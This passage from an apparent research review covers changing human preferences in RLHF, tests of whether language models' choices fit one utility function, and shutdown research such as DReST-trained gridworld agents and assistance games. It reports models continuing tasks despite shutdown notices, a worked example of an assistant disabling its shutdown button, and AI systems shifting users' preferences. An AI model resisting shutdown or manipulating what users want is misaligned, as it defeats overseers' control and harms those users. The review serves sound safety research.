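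Carroll and colleagues point out that language models flatter their users, as Sharma and others documented in 2023, and that recommenders promote clickbait. Both fit the theory, but neither is strong evidence that AI systems change what people want. Someone who rates a flattering answer highly may have misjudged it while wanting the same things as before. The dynamic reward MDP doesn't distinguish a change in preferences from a misjudgment, because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

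Experiments on social media give better evidence that software can change people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a study of 689,003 Facebook users in which altering what they saw changed the emotions they expressed. It also cites a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies measured the effects of a platform, so they don't show that training on user feedback leads a system to optimise for such effects. The examples of Diana, Bob and Derek show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

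### How stable people's answers are

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people's moral judgements vary over up to two weeks. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patient's number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past drinking and violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

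On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair around 6–20% of the time. They did so least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the features were more evenly divided.

These figures are compatible with a fixed reward function. Under the usual RLHF assumption about log-odds, someone who assigns one patient a reward 2 higher than the other's will still choose the lower-reward patient about 12% of the time, and more often if the difference is smaller. A person whose values never changed could therefore give inconsistent answers, especially to hard questions. Some of the reversals also happened within a single session, which leaves little time for values to change.

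Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models for two sessions predicted the same choices, after allowing for agreement by chance. The models disagreed more when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak, at 0.12. Random answers would cause some disagreement but wouldn't make it grow with time, so this is the study's better evidence that some people's way of deciding changed.

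Next, they split participants at the median on both measures, which put 147 in the group stable on both and 153 in the group unstable on both. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. The gap was only 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group.

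Some of the gap is unavoidable, since nobody can predict a random answer. But the personal models of unstable participants also became less accurate as more questions came between the training data and the answer being predicted. This trend was significant for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. The evidence is limited, because the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a few days. Larger changes might appear over years.

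### Changing answers without changing goals

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The players then compared short paths. Suppose one path goes two moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, and another goes two moves towards the goal. The first scores −1 and the second −2, so the first is better if only the points on the path matter. But the first path leaves the car four moves further from the goal than the second does, so the second is better by 3 points once the moves still needed to reach the goal are counted.

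A player with one clear goal, the highest final score, could reasonably prefer either path, depending on what they take the question to mean. An RLHF program has to assume one meaning, and it will learn the wrong reward function if people have the other in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to make people's answers fit the program's assumption:

| Intervention | People in each group | Towards points on the path | Towards good decisions |
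|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant score for each path | 39–43 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Clear effect | No effect |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small effect | Small effect, not significant |

The lesson about good decisions may not have carried over to the second game because it was tiring to apply. People's untrained answers were also fairly close to that standard, so there was less room for improvement. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a further test with random events, neither alternative significantly shifted answers in the intended direction, but one significantly shifted them towards the other standard.

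The interventions usually helped the program learn a better reward function. But teaching people to count the points on the path in the same game led to poor results, even though it changed their answers as intended. The groups were small, and points in a game are much simpler than moral values. Even so, the experiments give reason for caution about any measurement of drift. If a company rewords its questions or retrains its raters, the answers can shift even though nobody's goals have changed.

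### Tracking changes and discounting old data

The most direct response to changing preferences is to model the changes. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method that groups people by cognitive state, learns a reward function for each group, and uses records of many interactions to estimate how the AI's actions move people between states. The method requires that people share cognitive states and respond to the AI in similar ways, and that the records cover all the relevant possibilities. An earlier study by Carroll and others did something similar with simulated users of a recommender system.

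Even an accurate model of how Diana's preferences change leaves her trainer with three different verdicts. It also gives a system the knowledge it would need to change them on purpose, so if the objective rewards influencing her, a more accurate model makes the problem worse.

A simpler option is to give old answers less weight. Keswani and colleagues mention a method by Son and others that emphasises people's latest choices. Suppose each session counts half as much as the next one. Three sessions after Bob's conversion, his new answers make up 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 of a total weight of about 2, or roughly 87.5%, however long he avoided conspiracy theories before. This is appropriate if he changed his mind for good reasons, but if the AI converted him, it is now learning almost entirely from answers it led him to give.

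Discounting also wastes data when people haven't changed. With these weights, averaging a hundred sessions reduces random error only as much as averaging three sessions equally. Chowdhury and others take the opposite approach, with training methods that tolerate noisy answers. These methods suit people who are tired or distracted, but they may treat the first signs of a real change of mind as mistakes.

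### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Choosing between these methods requires knowing why someone's answers changed. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and to ignore arbitrary ones, such as those caused by fatigue. Their data show how hard it is to tell the difference. Many participants based their decisions on fewer features in later sessions, and they may have been saving effort or may have worked out what mattered to them. A designer should prefer the earlier answers in the first case and the later answers in the second, but the participants' choices would be the same in both.

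Keswani and colleagues therefore suggest asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This could help distinguish changes caused by tiredness from changes caused by reflection, but it is less useful against manipulation, because a successful manipulator also changes the reasons people give. After his conversion, Bob could explain at length why he thinks his new beliefs are true. To call the conversion illegitimate, a designer has to judge how it happened, and perhaps whether those beliefs are true.

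Another possibility is to model people's preferences about the change itself. In the dynamic reward MDP, a reward function scores what happens in the world but not changes in θ. Carroll and colleagues suggest that removing this restriction might help represent autonomy. Bob could then object to being converted, and Diana could agree to nudges but not to deception. But the converted Bob might approve of his conversion, so this approach faces Pettigrew's objection that preferences about preferences can change too.

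### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran argue that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, as in moral education or campaigns against smoking. They regard ParetoUD as too conservative because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their alternative, constructive alignment, is to guide how a person's preferences develop, within limits.

The model keeps the person's beliefs separate from their preferences, so it can distinguish someone who has been misled from someone who wants something new. It also separates the AI's actions from how the system presents information and asks questions, which designers control. Preferences have four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The AI tries to increase the person's estimated well-being, but may use only policies that meet certain constraints.

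One constraint is inner coherence. Let Dₜ measure how strongly the layers recommend different actions at time t. The AI must keep the discounted total within a limit ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε.

For example, a parent may work long hours to support their family and find that this is harming the family. An assistant could help them adjust the practical goal to serve the deeper commitment again. But conflict can also disappear in bad ways. A smoker who wants to quit feels a conflict between a craving and a commitment. The assistant could reduce D by helping them quit or by persuading them that their health doesn't matter, and both count equally in the formula.

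A further constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with the whole history when they look back on it with their final preferences. This protects people from short-term choices they will regret. But it has the same weakness as final reward, because an AI system can meet the constraint by changing the person's preferences so that they approve, as with the converted Bob, who has no regrets.

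Kanwal and Tran also want people's beliefs to remain well grounded and their preferences to be protected from manipulation. Those requirements could rule out Bob's conversion, but only with a workable definition of manipulation, which the other constraints don't provide. They present the theory as a sketch. An AI system would have to infer all four layers from behaviour and language, and someone would have to decide how much inner conflict is too much.

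The same questions arise for societies. Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could stand for a society's combined preferences, although these may form cycles that no reward function fits. Kanwal and Tran cite international surveys in which values differ between generations, and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's argument that the conditions people grow up in shape their core values. An AI system that served the values of the generation that trained it could hold back later generations, as initial reward does to Bob, while one that served later generations' values could gain by shaping those values. It is also harder for a society than for Diana to compare either outcome with what would have happened without the AI, because widely used AI systems would be part of the conditions the next generation grows up in.

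## Whether trained agents' choices fit one utility function

Developers fit reward functions to people's choices to train AI systems. Researchers can also fit utility functions to the systems' own choices to find out whether a trained model ranks outcomes consistently. Others have tried to train agents to leave some outcomes unranked, hoping they won't resist shutdown.

### One scale for 500 outcomes

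Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

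They then gave each outcome x a normal distribution of utilities, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On this account, the probability that the language model chooses x over y is

Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. The test is how accurately the fitted utilities predict the model's choices.

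Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were more consistent in several ways:

- The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately.
- Their preferences formed fewer cycles. In the largest models, three random outcomes had less than a 1% chance of forming a cycle, against 25% for a model that answered at random.
- Their answers were more decisive, and varied less between versions of the same comparison.
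- The utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes, even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election.

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but this is weak evidence, because a model whose preferences don't rank two outcomes still had to pick one. Combining the answers from both orders of the options can also hide how a model is choosing, since a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent.

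Another test resembles the problem of turning preferences into rewards. The researchers described 20 short processes, each with two starting states and two final states, one good and one bad. The two starting states had different probabilities of leading to the good final state. In more capable models, the utilities of all four states were closer to those that a reward for the final state alone would produce. The match was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work made a promotion less likely. This suggests that the models valued some states as a means to others.

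GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums after 1 to 60 months closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve. An agent that discounts this way can reverse its preferences as time passes. The questions can't show whether GPT-4o would do so, because they all compared money now with money later.

### Wording, neutral answers and long conversations

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software engineering work, and the utilities hardly changed. All these utilities average over both orders of the options, so the checks provide little evidence of how much a single answer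 depends on which option comes first.

A long conversation might change a model's preferences more than unrelated code does. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far language models drift from a user's original instructions over many turns. The drift levelled off, and reminders of the goal reduced it. This is encouraging about following instructions, but a model could keep to a user's goal while its own ranking of outcomes changed, or drift from the goal while its ranking stayed the same.

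The forced choice matters more. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's utilities implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared preferences between countries on two rating scales and found that a hierarchy appeared when the scale had no neutral option, while the countries' scores were more uniform when it had one.

Perhaps the model had no real preference, and the forced choice turned a slight tendency into a ranking. Or perhaps it had a preference that the neutral option let it avoid stating. Mazeika and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation, since GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's when asked outright. A neutral answer doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the model is indifferent between the options or has a gap in its preferences. Distinguishing indifference from a gap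 requires improving one option and checking whether the model then prefers it.

### Improving one option step by step

A model that prefers an outcome to some statement should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement. Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders. They had models choose between each step and each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, with the two options in each order half the time.

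Their main measure is the share of comparisons in which the outcome's win rate never falls from one step of the ladder to the next:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Consistency averaged 59.5% across all 16 configurations and didn't rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini, and even with reasoning on, it scored slightly below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 60.0%. Reasoning before answering improved consistency in most cases, though not for GLM-4.5-Hybrid.

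When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 91–99% of the time, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better. A model might therefore prefer the outcome to the statement, the improved outcome to the original, and the statement to the improved outcome, which is a cycle. A gap could explain why an improvement made no difference, but not why it firmly reversed a preference. Ajavi and colleagues report that preferences were usually firm, with win rates close to 0 or 1.

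The measure counts any dip in win rate along the ladder as a failure, however small, but counts a win rate that never changes as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat win rates and the smallest share of comparisons with a significant trend across the ladder, so its high score may partly reflect answers that improvements rarely affected. On a less strict test, the step on the ladder helped predict choices outside the data used for fitting in about 95% of ladders. The models clearly respond to improvements, but not reliably enough to give a full ranking. People might not produce one either, since participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study often changed their answers.

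These results are more compatible with the earlier ones than the titles suggest. One utility scale can predict most choices among very different outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid, and still fail on finer comparisons.

### Working for a preferred outcome

A model might rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring about the ones it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the choice experiment with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

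Then they set the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, as part of a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which prize was at stake. For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

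| Change to the prompt | Win rate of the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked prize instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize instead of none | 40.5% |

Offering prizes the models preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their entries. A plea did improve their work, so they weren't already doing their best. This counts against the explanation that an agent would do its best for any prize it liked at all if it could improve its entry without giving anything up. The models may instead have given no weight to a fictional sponsor. Harmful prizes did lower the quality, but developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping such causes, so the models needn't have weighed the consequences.

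Mazeika and colleagues had found that when the largest models gave free-form answers to questions such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time. Those answers are still stated choices, while Zhou and Ackerman's result is about effort, which matters more for the fear that a system will pursue goals nobody gave it.

A good fit therefore means that one ranking predicts a model's answers to new questions of the same kind, which Shah's trivial utility functions can't do. But a good fit doesn't show that the ranking guides the model's other behaviour.

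A close fit doesn't rule out gaps in an agent's preferences either. The owner who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album might choose between them at random, even if the egg comes with a dollar. The formula could assign a mean utility of 0 to the egg, 0.5 to the egg with a dollar, and 0.25 to the album, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both versions of the egg and 3 for the album. It would then predict that the owner will nearly always choose the egg with the dollar over the egg alone, but will choose the album over either version about half the time. These predictions match the owner's choices almost perfectly, and the gap appears only as the album's large variance.

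### Preferences only between histories of the same length

Thornley's proposal for shutdown depends on deliberately creating gaps in an agent's preferences. Thornley, Roman and colleagues call the aim "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST) in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). An agent that meets it has preferences between many pairs of histories that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but none between histories of different lengths. They define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as having no preference if it would choose between them at random.

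The reason for wanting such gaps is an earlier theorem by Thornley, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out in detail. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. An agent with complete preferences will usually have one of these preferences.

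Suppose an office assistant can disable its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 90% chance of stopping at noon with 4 reports finished and a 10% chance of running until evening and finishing 8. If it spends time disabling the button, the chances are reversed, but it finishes one report fewer in either case. An agent that maximises the expected number of reports disables the button, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6 is more than 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4. An agent of the kind Thornley wants compares outcomes only when they have the same stopping time. It leaves the button alone, because doing so yields 4 reports rather than 3 if it stops at noon, and 8 rather than 7 if it runs until evening.

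POST alone doesn't guarantee this choice, because it covers only histories, and the assistant is choosing between lotteries. Thornley and colleagues add the condition that an agent with no preference between two things won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. They argue that someone happy to let a coin decide would be foolish to pay to bias it. They also assume that resisting shutdown always means giving something up. Otherwise, the agent might resist at random.

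### A reward for varying the length

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series of runs. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. An agent that had used every length equally often would have N = (i − 1)/k and receive the usual reward, so the exponent measures how much it has overused the chosen length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has just made ten long runs gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 times the usual reward for another long one, and 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69 times for a short one.

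The agent does best by choosing between the lengths at random. It can't alternate, because nothing it observes distinguishes one run from the next. Suppose a series has two runs and the agent collects everything it can in both. The first run earns 1. The second earns 0.949 if it has the same length as the first, and 1.054 if it doesn't. An agent that chooses the long run with probability p gets two different lengths with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Choosing each length with equal probability earns 2.001 on average, while always choosing the same length earns 1.949. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, the best policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

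### Results in gridworlds

In the main experiment, an agent moves around a small grid that contains three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. A run ends after four steps unless the agent walks onto a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

Usefulness is the average share of the available value that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths, −Σ p log₂ p, which with two lengths is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one and 1 for an agent that tosses a coin. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 runs each:

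| Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The ordinary agents pressed the button almost every time. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and usually took the best coin whether or not they pressed it. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, which Thornley and colleagues take as evidence that making an agent easy to shut down requires little extra training.

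Dividing by m requires the designer to know how much the agent could achieve in a run of each length, which is unrealistic for complex tasks, so a second experiment left the division out. One length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. That is a wide range, but a neutrality of 0.5 allows an agent to choose one length 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing at random with uneven odds is good enough, because the agent would still be foolish to give anything up to shift the odds further.

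### Whether the results would carry over

These agents store a separate set of action probabilities for each situation in a tiny, predictable world. Thornley and colleagues say that every difference between this setting and an advanced system in the wider world is a limitation, and they planned tests with neural networks and unfamiliar gridworlds. Thorstad mentions that Cullen and others later trained deep reinforcement learning agents with DReST, again in gridworlds.

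The most important untested assumption is that agents that choose randomly between lengths will also be unwilling to give something up to change the odds of each length. The agents learned to choose evenly between two lengths when either was available for certain, but the office assistant can give something up to change the odds. Thornley and colleagues propose training agents in predictable gridworlds and then adding buttons that work only some of the time, which would test this directly.

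Further training might also close the gaps. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time, so later training a neutral agent on ordinary tasks would probably push it in the same direction. If Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts is right, a capable agent might even close some gaps itself. The main experiments don't test either possibility, since each agent has the same reward function throughout. In DReST's favour, neutrality is simple to reward, so it may be easier to instil than a full set of human values.

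Thorstad argues that solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The usefulness measure in the gridworld experiments leaves out part of this loss, so the results conflict with the claim less than they seem to. Ignoring discounting, an agent that always chooses the longer run collects 3, while one that splits its runs evenly between long and short collects 2.5 on average. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares an agent only with others that chose the same length.

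Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how much systems would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told thirteen models, partway through a set of mathematics problems, that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept going in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad reasonably concludes that these results are weak evidence that models resist clear requests, and none of the tasks involved serious harm.

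### Gaps in the preferences of the person in charge

Gaps in people's preferences may also matter for safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. The robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either approves the plan or switches the robot off.

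Suppose the robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to the person, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting has an expected value of 0. If the person always judges correctly, deferring to them is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the person errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, still better than acting. But a robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 expects only 8 from deferring to the same person, so it acts without asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if the person makes mistakes, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Uncertainty isn't always enough, because the person may err too often for deferring to help.

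Incomplete preferences make people look more error-prone than they are. Someone who can't rank medicine and music, but has to keep choosing between them, may choose medicine one day and music the next. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes and have less reason to defer to that person. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot to learn several utility functions instead of one, and want to let people answer that they can't choose. Most methods for training chatbots on human comparisons don't allow that answer.

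Their argument about shutdown concerns the continuity axiom. If the utility of obeying a shutdown instruction is added to the utility of the task, a large enough task can outweigh it. For example, if the penalty for evading shutdown is 100, a robot will evade it to finish a task worth 150. They propose giving the instruction strict priority, so that no task can justify evading it, however valuable. The robot's preference between staying on and shutting down also has to be conditional on what the person has said. Thorstad compares this kind of preference to a dog's when it wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

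The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong. If no task can be worth more than 150, a penalty of 151 is enough to deter the robot whenever it knows that it would be evading shutdown. Obedience needs strict priority only if even the smallest risk of evasion must be ruled out. A robot with that priority would abandon any amount of useful work to raise its chance of hearing the shutdown instruction by one in a billion.

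The results also assume that there is a single person and that the robot's only goal is to satisfy that person's preferences. They assume that the person reports those preferences honestly, and that the robot starts with correct assumptions about the range of possible preferences and the noise in the answers. Finally, they assume that the person's preferences stay the same throughout the game. Diana's trainer breaks this last assumption because its actions change what she wants.
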